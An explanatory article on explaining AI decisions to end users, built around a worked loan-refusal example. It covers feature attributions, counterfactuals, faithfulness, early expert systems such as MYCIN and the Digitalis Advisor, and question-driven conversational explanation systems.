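# Explaining AI decisions to end users: question answering and natural-language justification

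## What it means to explain a decision to an end user

Explainable AI is a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Some of this research concerns explanations written in ordinary language for people who did not build the system. These explanations may answer a question about a decision or briefly explain the decision when it is delivered. Lenders and benefit agencies use software to decide on applications, so the reader often has money or a home at stake.

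A person applies to a bank for a loan, is refused by the bank's scoring software, and asks why. In some places the law requires the bank to answer. The applicant is an *affected person*, someone the decision is about, who may never have touched the software. The loan officer who reads the score and has to pass on an answer is an *end user*, someone who uses an AI system's output without building or maintaining the system. An applicant who applies through the bank's app and reads the result there is both. The *developers* built the scoring model and fix it when it goes wrong. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides people differently, with a separate group for validators. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), developers want to improve or debug the model, decision-makers want to know how far to trust it, and the people it affects want a different result or grounds to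 contest the one they have.

### A score worked by hand

Real credit models can be far more complicated than the one below, but with a toy model anyone can check whether an explanation is right. Suppose the bank computes

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 8 × missed payments − 0.4 × debt ratio

with income in thousands a year and the debt ratio (yearly debt payments as a share of income) in percent, and approves anyone who scores 50 or more. The applicant earns 40, has missed two payments and has a debt ratio of 35. That gives 40 + 20 − 16 − 14 = 30, and the bank refuses.

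An *explanation* is an account of how or why the system reached its output. The line of arithmetic just given is an explanation, though not a user-friendly one. A *justification* is an account of why the output is a good one, and it may not describe how the system got there. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of work on explanation in philosophy and psychology, makes the same distinction. If the loan officer tells the applicant that people who have missed payments tend to fall behind again, that is a justification, and it may be sound whether or not the bank's formula includes missed payments.

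*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) also distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that are easy to confuse. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually determined the model's output, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. If the officer blames a short employment history, many applicants will accept the explanation, but it is unfaithful because employment history is not an input to the formula. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. They add that asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not test its faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need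 the explanation.

The formula is a *global* explanation of how the bank scores everybody, but the applicant asked for a *local* explanation of a single decision. The two are similar when there are only three inputs, but an applicant can still know the formula without knowing what about their own case led to the rejection. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue more generally in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that an explainable model does not guarantee explainable decisions.

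### What counted most?

Miller's survey found that people who ask why something happened nearly always mean why it happened *rather than something else*, even when they don't state the alternative. The question "What counted most?" also leaves a comparison unstated. The applicant lost 16 points for the two missed payments and 14 for the debt ratio, but nearly everyone has some debt, so identifying what set this applicant back requires comparing them with someone else.

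The average applicant earns 50, has missed half a payment and has a debt ratio of 25. The formula gives this applicant 40 + 25 − 4 − 10 = 51, just enough for a loan. A *feature attribution* is a list of numbers showing how much each input raised or lowered the output. For a formula like the bank's, each number is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

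| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −8 | −12 |
| Debt ratio (percent) | 35 | 25 | −0.4 | −4 |
| Total | | | | −21 |

The total of −21 is exactly the gap between 51 and 30. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular method for computing attributions. SHAP reduces to the rule in the table when the model is a weighted sum and the inputs are assumed to vary independently. In more complicated models, the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others, so the order in which they are filled in matters. SHAP averages each input's effect over all possible orders, and the attributions still add up to the whole gap. LIME, an older method, fits a weighted sum to the complicated model near the case being explained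 and takes the attributions from that sum.

So missed payments counted most, at least when the applicant is compared with the average one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine how much depends on that comparison. The official commentary on US credit rules describes two example methods for picking the reasons to give a refused borrower. One compares the borrower with all applicants, the other with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose people who only just get a loan from this bank earn 60 on average, have missed 1.5 payments and have a debt ratio of 20, for an average score of 50. Compared with them, the refused applicant's attributions are −10 for income, −6 for debt and −4 for missed payments. Missed payments now rank last instead of first, although the applicant and the formula are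 the same.

Both lists are faithful. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the demand for faithfulness is incompletely specified, because choices such as the comparison can only be settled by considering the explanation's purpose. For credit refusals they favour a comparison close to the pass mark, since the borrower wants to know why the bank refused rather than approved. That seems right for this applicant too. But because the choice is open, a bank could pick a comparison that suits itself without writing anything false.

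### What could the applicant change?

Neither list shows the applicant how to get the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make this objection to attributions in general. If income and loan amount top the list of reasons for a refusal, the applicant still cannot tell whether changing one would be enough, or whether changing both would still fail.

A *counterfactual explanation* states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they concern. In their example, a loan applicant earning £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. One can find such an explanation by trying different inputs and watching the output, without looking inside the model.

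For the bank's applicant, the natural place to start is missed payments, which have the largest attribution against the average. Clearing both adds 16 points and brings the score to 46, which is still a refusal. Lowering the debt ratio to 25 as well adds 4 more, and 50 is a pass. The bank would therefore have approved the applicant with no missed payments and a debt ratio of 25. No missed payments and an income of 48 would also have given 50. Wachter and colleagues expected that there could be more than one counterfactual, and thought that several varied ones would often help a person more than the single smallest change.

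The applicant has already missed the payments, which is a problem for both of these. Methods that generate this kind of advice have to mark such inputs somehow. *ElliCE* (2026) classes historical records, like demographic characteristics, as things a person cannot modify. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) treats the late-payment counts in a real credit dataset as changeable, but only as a result of something else the borrower does. Which description is better depends on the lender. If the bank counts only the last few years, the applicant can wait until the missed payments no longer count.

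If the applicant can't wait, they can change only their income or debt. Paying off every debt would bring the score to 44. If the debt ratio stayed at 35 percent, the applicant would have to double their income to 80,000. That figure is too pessimistic, because the debt ratio depends on income. The applicant pays 14,000 a year on debts, so at an income of 70,000 the ratio falls to 20 percent and the score comes to 51. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reports this as a standing weakness of counterfactual advice, which tends to treat inputs as if each could change alone.

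Against the average applicant, then, "what counted most?" has the answer "missed payments", and "what could I change?" has the answer "income and debt".

The applicant might also want to show that the bank got it wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish *recourse*, which means changing a future decision, from *contestability*, which they define as having information that can support a demand to revoke a past one. The two usually depend on different inputs. A person who suspects discrimination needs to know whether a different race or age would have changed the result, but that information is useless for recourse. If one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else with the same name, the applicant needs to know that the bank counted two, which a counterfactual about income would not reveal.

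An explanation can therefore give a true reason without being useful, and this happens outside toy formulas too. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals under real access-control policies and simplified versions of US benefit rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the $100,000 limit and also owned a home it could live in. Either fact bars admission. The model's explanation correctly cited the assets but left out the home. A family that acted on it would reduce its assets, reapply, and be refused again. For refusals with several reasons, 37 percent of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full would have left the person refused again, whatever they did about the facts cited.

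### Where the words come from

Systems that explain themselves in sentences fall into two families. In the first, software computes an explanation, such as the attributions −5, −12 and −4, and then turns it into text: "Your score was below average mainly because of two missed payments." *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) describes two ways to write the text. Some systems fill in a template, which gives the designers control but produces stiff prose. Others pass the numbers to a language model. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of how people take advice from several AIs, has a typical example of this second method. The researchers used SHAP to find the three inputs that contributed most to each prediction, then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write a short explanation based on them. Deriving an explanation from the system's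 own workings goes back to the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s.

In the second family, a model writes its own explanation. For example, a language model reads the loan application and produces both the refusal and a paragraph of reasons. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) trains a single model to do this for both experts and consumers, partly because simply asking a model to write for the underwriter and then for the applicant can change the decision as well as the wording. There is no list of attributions to check the paragraph against. Jacovi and Goldberg saw the risk of unfaithful explanations in an earlier form of this approach, in which developers trained a text generator on explanations that people had written. Such training rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness.

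Arunkumar's refusals fall between the families, because fixed rules made each decision and a language model that had no part in it wrote the explanation. The results give some idea of how much it helps to compute the reasons first. When Arunkumar asked three small models to state what the applicant should change, changing the facts they cited could lead to approval in only 25 to 34 percent of cases. When the prompt included every reason computed from the rules, the average was 95 percent. The strongest models needed less help. Given the text of the rules, they reached 92 to 99 percent on refusals with several reasons, but averaged 84 percent on those with four or more.

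### Three tests

Researchers differ in which of three tests they have in mind when they call an explanation good. One is whether the explanation is true of the model. Anyone can check this for the bank's formula by doing the arithmetic. Nobody can directly observe how a language model reaches a decision, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers instead use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

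Another test is whether the person understands the explanation. Many studies ask people how well they feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, added machine-written text to technical charts and measured perceived understanding and perceived trust. A stricter test is to ask the person to predict a decision, such as whether somebody with the applicant's income and debts, but only one missed payment, would have got the loan. They would not, because the score would be 38. A person who can answer that has a usable *mental model*, a working idea of how the system behaves.

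Finally, an explanation should improve what people do. It should help the loan officer accept the system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called *appropriate reliance*. It should also help the applicant succeed on a second application or catch an error.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. The explanation about the family's assets was true and easy to follow, but it would have led them to another refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, a system that highlights words in a text to show what its answer depended on. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its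 answers.

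## Why tools built for developers do not serve users

A *developer-facing tool* is software that helps the builders of a model find and fix its faults. Such a tool can show far more about a refused loan than a letter to the applicant could, but most of that information helps developers rather than the applicant. Researchers first ran into this problem in the 1970s, with medical programs that could print each step of their reasoning in English and still leave a doctor unsure of the reasons for those steps.

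### The same refusal in a debugging tool

Google released the What-If Tool in 2018 so that developers could examine a model without writing much code. Suppose the bank's developers load their scoring formula into it, along with 10,000 past applications and a record of which borrowers repaid. The tool shows each application as a dot. A developer can click the refused applicant's dot, change the two missed payments to none, run the formula again and see the score rise from 30 to 46. The tool can also find the most similar application that the formula approves. On another tab, the developer can raise the pass mark from 50 to 55 and see how many borrowers the bank would have turned away, how many of those had repaid, and whether they mostly belong to one group.

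The applicant could do little with any of this. The most similar approved application belongs to another customer, whose income and debts the bank has to keep private. Only someone who can raise the pass mark needs to know what raising it would do. Changing the inputs and rerunning the formula would be useful, but the applicant would have to guess which changes to try, and the tool would let them try impossible ones, such as erasing missed payments.

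| | Developer | Applicant or loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where does the model go wrong? | Why this refusal, and what now? |
| Background knowledge | Statistics, and how the bank collects its data | The applicant's own finances, or the bank's lending policy |
| Time | Days, spread over many cases | Minutes, for one case |
| Power over the model | Can change the formula, the data or the pass mark | Can only change the application or dispute the result |
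| Access to data | All past applications and repayments | One application |
| Cost of a misleading answer | A wasted test, or a fault that stays in the model | A pointless year of saving, or a mistake that nobody appeals |

Misleading a developer can also do harm, because a fault that stays in the model can affect thousands of applicants. But a developer can check one chart against another, or against next year's repayments, while an applicant usually has only a single letter to rely on.

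### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

The 1970s programs were *expert systems*, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Researchers at Stanford University built one of the best known, MYCIN, to help doctors identify bacteria and choose antibiotics. Under a typical rule, a round shape and a negative reaction to a dye called the Gram stain are together strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism is *Neisseria*.

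MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it went through the rules that could establish the identity. If a rule depended on a fact the program did not have yet, such as the organism's category, finding that fact became a new goal with its own rules. When no rule could supply a fact, the program asked the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program recorded these steps in a *history tree*, in which each new goal is placed below the rule that required it.

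The explanations came from that tree. In one example, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program then does the following:

1. It restates the command as a full question, so that the doctor can see how it has interpreted the single word: why is it important to know whether the patient caught this in hospital?
2. It moves up the tree to the rule that needs the answer and the goal which that rule serves. Here the goal is to determine the organism's category.
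3. It lists the conditions of the rule that it has already established. The stain is negative, the organism is rod-shaped, and it can live with or without oxygen.
4. It prints the remaining condition and the conclusion. If the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

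Typing WHY again moves up another level, and the program replies that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity. Typing HOW moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it names the rule it used and gives weights of 0.8 for this conclusion and 0.2 for an organism that avoids oxygen. When the doctor asks how it established the stain, it answers "You said so" and gives the number of the earlier question.

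Doctors could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a different conclusion, and it would show what had kept the relevant rules from applying. This fits Miller's later finding that people who ask why usually have an alternative in mind. MYCIN produced its English from templates. Its rules were built from about 60 kinds of building block, each with its own phrase, so the program could translate a new rule without anyone writing new text for it.

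MYCIN's explanations were very faithful, because the rule on the screen was the one the program was using. But a specialist and a student got the same reply. Wallis and Shortliffe, who later worked on adjusting explanations to the user's expertise, noted that MYCIN did not consider the questioner's aims or characteristics.

### A rule it could recite but not justify

Under one MYCIN rule, an infection in a patient who lives in the San Joaquin Valley may be fungal. A fungus in the soil of that part of California causes valley fever, which people catch by breathing in dust. The rule is obvious to a doctor who knows this, but a doctor who didn't could type WHY and get only the rule back in English. MYCIN couldn't give the reason because it contained nothing about soil or dust. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US military research agency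 DARPA, uses the rule to show what early explanations lacked.

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, discovered how much its rules left out when he tried to use them to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, he traces the problem to the WHY command, which the program treated as "Which rule contains this goal, and what does that rule draw a conclusion about?" A student who typed it might have wanted to know why the rule was true. One rule, for example, was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without that information, so nobody had included it.

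Students also need to learn what to ask a patient first. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had typed in the alcoholism rule earlier. That explanation would be faithful to the program but would teach the student nothing about medicine.

The omissions were not careless. Mueller and colleagues point out that MYCIN's designers expected doctors to know the background, and that printing any readable explanation from a record of the program's reasoning was a considerable advance at the time. Asking physicians did not always supply the missing reasons, either. When Clancey and his colleagues asked them to justify rules they followed themselves, they very often could not.

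To supply reasons, Clancey had to add knowledge that the diagnosis did not use. He wrote a program that connected 40 of MYCIN's meningitis rules to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholics have weaker defences and may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs. The reader had to fill in the remaining steps, such as how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain's lining.

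### What calcium has to do with it

Similar problems turned up in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that becomes poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. William Swartout had given the program the ability to explain itself, and Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, reproduces an exchange that shows its limits. The program asks for the level of calcium in the patient's blood, and the doctor types "why?" It replies that its top goal is to begin therapy, that one step towards this is to check sensitivities, and that it is now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. (Mueller and colleagues credit this reply to XPLAIN, Swartout's later system, but it comes from the older program.)

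The reply correctly locates the question within the program's plan, but a doctor would want to know what calcium has to do with digitalis. High calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can set off a dangerous rhythm. So when calcium was above 10, the program set a reduction factor of 0.75 for the dose. The programmer had to know the medical reason to write that step, but the computer could carry it out without that knowledge. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why it calls for baking powder.

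Other replies hid the useful information among record-keeping details. When a patient had myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, the program reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a factor to 0.67 and added the condition to a third list. Only the factor gave any hint that the dose would go down. A developer might want to check the list changes, but a doctor would find them baffling.

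In 1979 Swartout had medical students and more senior trainees use the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which the program could have explained. Another asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout answered that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not have given that reason. Another user did not understand the program's question about whether the patient's kidney function was stable, because this patient's was abnormal but steady. The trials were informal and their results were not formally analyzed, but they showed that real users wanted more than an account of the program's steps.

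Swartout built XPLAIN to keep the programmer's reasons. He had a second program write the dosing program and record why each part was there. This automatic programmer started from an abstract goal, such as anticipating poisoning. It drew on one collection of medical facts, such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and another of general methods, such as lowering a drug's dose when the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. It applied the methods to the facts to produce the instructions for checking calcium. When a doctor asked about calcium, XPLAIN could follow the record back to the fact about the heart.

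Swartout (1983) reports that XPLAIN rebuilt major parts of the Digitalis Advisor and gave better explanations of its behaviour. Most of the methods would also work for other drugs, given new facts. XPLAIN still could not help a user who was unsure what "stable" meant, because that would have required a model of how the user's understanding of a word differed from the program's.

### Retelling the steps is not explaining

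In 1988 Johanna Moore and Swartout named the mistake behind the earlier programs the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that summarising how a program reached a conclusion explains the conclusion. Mueller and colleagues point out that such a summary can be true without telling users what they wanted to know, and that users may not even understand it.

XPLAIN's successor, the Explainable Expert System, treated explanation as a separate problem for the computer to solve. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore set out to record the knowledge that designers normally leave out of a program. The system could then use *text planning*, which means deciding what to tell the reader, and in what order, before producing any sentences. The project's final report, Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes planning a response together with answering a follow-up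 question. The two belong together because if a doctor reads an answer and types "why?" again, the right reply depends on what the doctor has just read. Moore and Swartout therefore wanted systems to interpret each question in light of the conversation so far, and to have another way of explaining ready if the first one failed. Conversational systems from the 2020s, such as TalkToModel, also have to handle follow-up questions.

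Michael Wick and William Thompson went further in 1992 with a system called REX. It left the expert system's reasoning unchanged and used a second program to reconstruct an easier-to-follow argument for the conclusion. Human specialists often do something similar. A mechanic may find a fault after an hour of false starts, then leave those out when explaining the fault to the customer.

A reconstructed argument is clearer, but it is a justification, so it may be no more faithful to the system's reasoning than blaming the bank's refusal on a short employment history. MYCIN avoided this problem by translating its code directly into text, so the explanation always agreed with the code, which Swartout counted among the method's advantages. XPLAIN kept much of this advantage because it based its explanations on the same record that had produced the program. REX gave up more of it to make its explanations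 easier to understand, and systems that write their own justifications face the same trade-off between faithfulness and clarity.

### Doctors wanted explanations, and developers got them

There was good evidence that users wanted explanations. Around 1980, Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 requirements for a medical advice program on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions to physicians came first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis came 14th, at −0.45, so the physicians on average considered it unimportant. The only requirement rated lower was that the program become the standard for acceptable medical practice.

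The sample was not typical of the profession. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 came from Stanford's medical school and nearby practices, where 41 percent of the people contacted replied. The course-takers were more optimistic about how computers would affect medicine, but the two groups did not differ noticeably in what they demanded of a program. The low score for infallibility makes sense, because physicians are used to consultants who are sometimes wrong, and an explanation gives them a chance to notice the mistake.

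Yet the explanations mostly helped the people who built the programs, partly because of where they came from. According to the MYCIN team's own account, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, WHY started as a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The researchers realised that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. They wrote the translation, and later renamed and extended the command, but it could still show only what had been useful for finding errors in the rules.

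The programs also had few users besides their developers. MYCIN's consultations took 20 minutes, doctors had to type in all the patient data, and the wards had no computer terminals. Mueller and colleagues suggest that many systems of the period were more useful to developers partly because they were research projects that never went into practical use. The researchers' assumptions also played a role. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that the team had expected explanations to help medical experts improve the program. The team expected ordinary users to learn from the program and did not consider that they might know things the rules lacked.

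The complaint that tools built for developers do not serve users was familiar by the end of the 1980s. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) judged that edited records of a program's reasoning helped with debugging but were of limited value to most users.

### The same pattern with modern models

Expert systems went out of fashion, and little new research on explanation appeared from the early 1990s to the early 2010s, according to Mueller and colleagues. Research revived when *neural networks*, models that learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote, came into wide use. Mueller and colleagues divide the newer work by audience, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. Many papers visualise the inside of networks for other researchers, while other systems, often built around question answering, explain outputs to people who are not developers.

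They also expected the new systems to repeat old mistakes, from a worse starting point. MYCIN's rules came from doctors and used medical terms, so a doctor could understand even a plain restatement of them. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote, so it is hard to produce even the kind of summary that researchers had rejected as inadequate in the 1980s.

In *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017), Miller, Howe and Sonenberg argued that AI researchers were designing explanations to suit themselves. The title borrows from a book by the software designer Alan Cooper, who argued that programmers left in charge of design will make products that suit programmers. The three researchers looked through 23 papers that a workshop on explainable AI had listed as related work, and found that few drew on what psychologists and philosophers know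 about how people explain things. The sample is small, and it shows only what researchers cite, not what companies do.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. They found that most explanations in use went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models, rather than to the people those models affected. A typical use was to look at feature attributions before releasing a model, to check that it relied on sensible inputs. The interviews do not show how common each practice was across the industry, but they suggest that a company can invest seriously in explainability without explaining anything to its customers.

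Developers can also misread these tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two explanation tools, one of them the standard SHAP software, on income data in which the researchers had planted faults. They also surveyed 197 data scientists. In general, the data scientists trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts displayed. One planted fault changed the ages of some high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as can happen when someone fills in missing values. The charts then made 38 look like an age of unusually high income. One participant could not explain why, but accepted it because the chart showed it.

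These data scientists read a plausible story into a chart despite their technical training, so the tools can mislead the people they were built for as well as end users. Still, the data scientists had the dataset and could have counted the people aged 38, which a loan officer who sees only one applicant's chart cannot do.

Putting the output into words would be one way to reach a wider audience. *A survey on XAI and natural language explanations* (Cambria, Malandri and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 70 papers published between 2006 and 2021. The researchers searched for work that combined explainable AI with natural language and kept only papers from well-ranked journals and conferences. Even among these, only a handful considered explaining things to end users in ordinary language or had a method that could produce such explanations. Most did not mention an audience, and almost all of those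 gave explanations that suited only technical readers.

The survey ends before fluent language models came into wide use. Since then, turning a list of attributions into a paragraph has become easy, but the older weakness remains. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of the academic literature on how systems present explanations, reports that presentation is often an afterthought in the design of AI systems. It also reports that involving users throughout the design, standard advice for other software, remains relatively rare in explainable AI, and it cites several studies according to which most of the field relies on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

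Making explanations easier to read does not by itself make them useful to users. MYCIN's explanations were in readable English, but its users still could not find out why the San Joaquin Valley mattered. Arunkumar found a similar problem with fluent modern explanations, many of which were true but did not help with a second application. Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed designs in research papers, so their findings do not show whether companies now send customers more explanations than they did when Bhatt and colleagues interviewed them.

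### What a simple explanation can hide

Developers and users need some of the same explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives five reasons for wanting them (understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion) and stresses that these overlap. Both the person who maintains a system and the person responsible for acting on its advice have to understand its knowledge. Neches and colleagues, who designed the Explainable Expert System, similarly argued that recording the reasons behind a program would make it easier for users to understand and for developers to maintain.

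Simplifying an answer can also remove the part that matters. Cambria and colleagues illustrate the kind of system they want with an imaginary conversation about software that sorts job advertisements. A user asks why it ignored the word "senior", and it answers that the word is too general. When the user asks for an answer suitable for a data scientist, it cites a statistic about how distinctive the word is in the training data. When the user claims to be the developer, it says that "senior" is on a list of words to ignore but the similar word "experienced" is not.

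The paper presents this as good adaptation to the audience, and its authors knew of no system that could do all of it. But only the developer's answer reveals a fault that someone could fix in a minute. An employer whose advertisement ended up in the wrong category would take "too general" to mean that the software had judged the word, and would have no reason to suspect an inconsistent list.

The bank could run into the same trouble. Suppose its computers store 99 when they have no information about missed payments, and the formula treats this as a real count. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 35 who had never missed a payment would then score 40 + 20 − 792 − 14 = −746. The letter would give missed payments as the main reason for the refusal. This explanation is faithful, since the 99 did determine the score, and it sounds reasonable. A developer who plotted all the scores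 would see a strange cluster far below zero and find the error within minutes.

The applicant could find the error even faster if the letter gave the number, because anyone told they had missed 99 payments would call the bank. The applicant may be the only person who can catch a smaller error. If the bank recorded two missed payments for someone who missed one, the record would look normal on any chart a developer could draw.

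## Working out what the user is asking

A *conversational explanation system* answers a person's questions about a model over several turns. A bank's refusal letter answers a single question that the bank has chosen, but an applicant who can type questions into the bank's app may ask a different one. The software then has to work out which calculation would answer it. It also has to interpret messages that depend on the previous message, such as "and if I'd missed only one?"

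### Nine kinds of question

Designers of these systems often begin with the XAI (explainable AI) question bank, a list of questions people might ask about a model. To build it, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, first identified nine kinds of question that existing explanation methods could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience staff at IBM about what the users of their products wanted to know. Of the 170 user questions they collected, 124 fitted the nine kinds. They set aside 22 of the others as too specific and used the rest to add a tenth group for miscellaneous questions.

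The refused applicant, who scored 30, could ask the bank a question of each kind:

| Kind | Question | What the software does | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did you refuse me? | Computes a feature attribution | Mainly your two missed payments, compared with the average applicant |
| Why not | Why didn't you approve me? | Searches for a counterfactual | With no missed payments and a debt ratio of 25, you would have passed |
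| What if | What if I had missed only one payment? | Runs the formula again | You would have scored 38, still a refusal |
| How to get another result | What can I do to get the loan? | Searches for a counterfactual among the inputs you can change | Earn 70,000 while paying the same amount on your debts |
| How to keep this result | Up to what income would you still refuse me? | Searches for the range that leaves the result unchanged | Anything below 80,000, if your debt ratio stays at 35 |
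| How it works | How do you score people? | Shows the formula, or a simplified version of a more complicated model | Income raises the score, and missed payments and debt lower it |
| Accuracy | How often are you wrong? | Compares past decisions with repayments | The share of approved borrowers who failed to repay |
| Data | Whose records did you learn from? | Looks up the documentation | This bank's past borrowers |
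| Output | What does a score of 30 mean? | Looks up the documentation | The pass mark is 50 |

"Why" and "why not" sound alike but can draw attention to different factors. The debt ratio, for example, comes last in the attribution but is part of the counterfactual. The bank can only partly answer the accuracy question. It can count how many of the people it approved failed to repay, but it never finds out how many of the people it refused would have repaid, which is probably what this applicant wants to know.

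Two people can also ask the same question for different reasons. One designer, who worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries, told Liao and colleagues that users needed to know the reason for a delay because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about bad weather, for example, but might fix a smaller problem with a quick phone call.

The researchers started from existing methods, so the question bank favours questions that software could already answer. It also relies on designers' accounts of what users need. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) points out that these designers drew on their general experience instead of discussing a particular system in use. It also found only a few papers that had used the question bank to study users' needs.

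### What people asked about the Titanic

Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, collected questions directly from users through an online chatbot that discussed a model predicting who would have survived the sinking of the Titanic. Users could describe themselves as passengers or play one of two ready-made characters, see their chances of survival, and type anything they liked. Kuźba and Biecek analysed 621 conversations from a two-week period, leaving out irrelevant ones and those with fewer than three messages.

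General "why" questions came up in 73 conversations and "what if" questions in 72. "What do you know about me?" came up in 57, but a button on the screen had suggested it. People asked about the data in 54 conversations, for example how many women survived. They asked which inputs mattered in 31 and how to improve their chances in 24. Only 14 conversations included a question about the model itself, such as which algorithm it used or how accurate it was.

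Only one conversation included an explicit question about why two passengers had different predictions. As Miller's findings would suggest, other users left the comparison unstated, as in "Why is my chance so low?", or made it through follow-ups such as "what about Jack?" or by entering several passengers in turn. Some asked about race, nationality or income, none of which the model used. Replying that the model does not use income would be correct but incomplete, because the model did use ticket class and fare, which differed between rich and poor passengers.

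Most of the users came from the data science community, and the answers had no real consequences for them. People who have just been refused a loan would presumably ask how to improve their chances more often than these users did.

Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed people who needed explanations for their work. Of the 26, 14 were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers studying models for decisions such as loan approvals. All of them already used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and nearly all wanted to discuss a model's predictions in conversation. Their more specific wishes were:

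- not having to learn commands (24 of 26)
- being told how accurate an explanation is (24)
- follow-up questions that build on earlier ones (23)
- answers in real time (21)
- a system that chooses the explanation method for them (17)

The last wish is understandable, since only 11 of the 26 understood the technical details of LIME and nobody understood those of any other method. The interviewees were experienced users of explanation tools rather than members of the public. The interviews recorded what they wanted but didn't test whether a conversation would help them.

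### Looking up a known question

A simple way to use the question bank is to have the software find the listed question closest to what the user typed and give the answer prepared for it. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert built such a system, X-Agent, described in *From Black Boxes to Conversations* (2022). They found that only 23 of the 73 questions in the finished bank require an explanation method. Most of the others need a stored fact, such as the size of the training data, or a fresh run of the model.

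The researchers had no collection of real questions for training, so they had the language model GPT-3 rephrase the questions in the bank and asked seven people to check the results. Suppose a user asks, "How could I change only Occupation to get >50K?", about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. X-Agent replaces "Occupation" with a placeholder for any input and ">50K" with a placeholder for any result. It then converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network picks the most likely match from the bank. The matched question determines both the explanation method and the reply template. If the network gives its best match a probability below 50 percent, X-Agent asks the user to rephrase.

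The network chose correctly for 72 percent of all questions and 85 percent of those that need an explanation method. But the test questions were paraphrases written by GPT-3, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test the system with users. X-Agent also assumes that each message contains everything needed to answer it and that users spell the names of inputs exactly as in the data.

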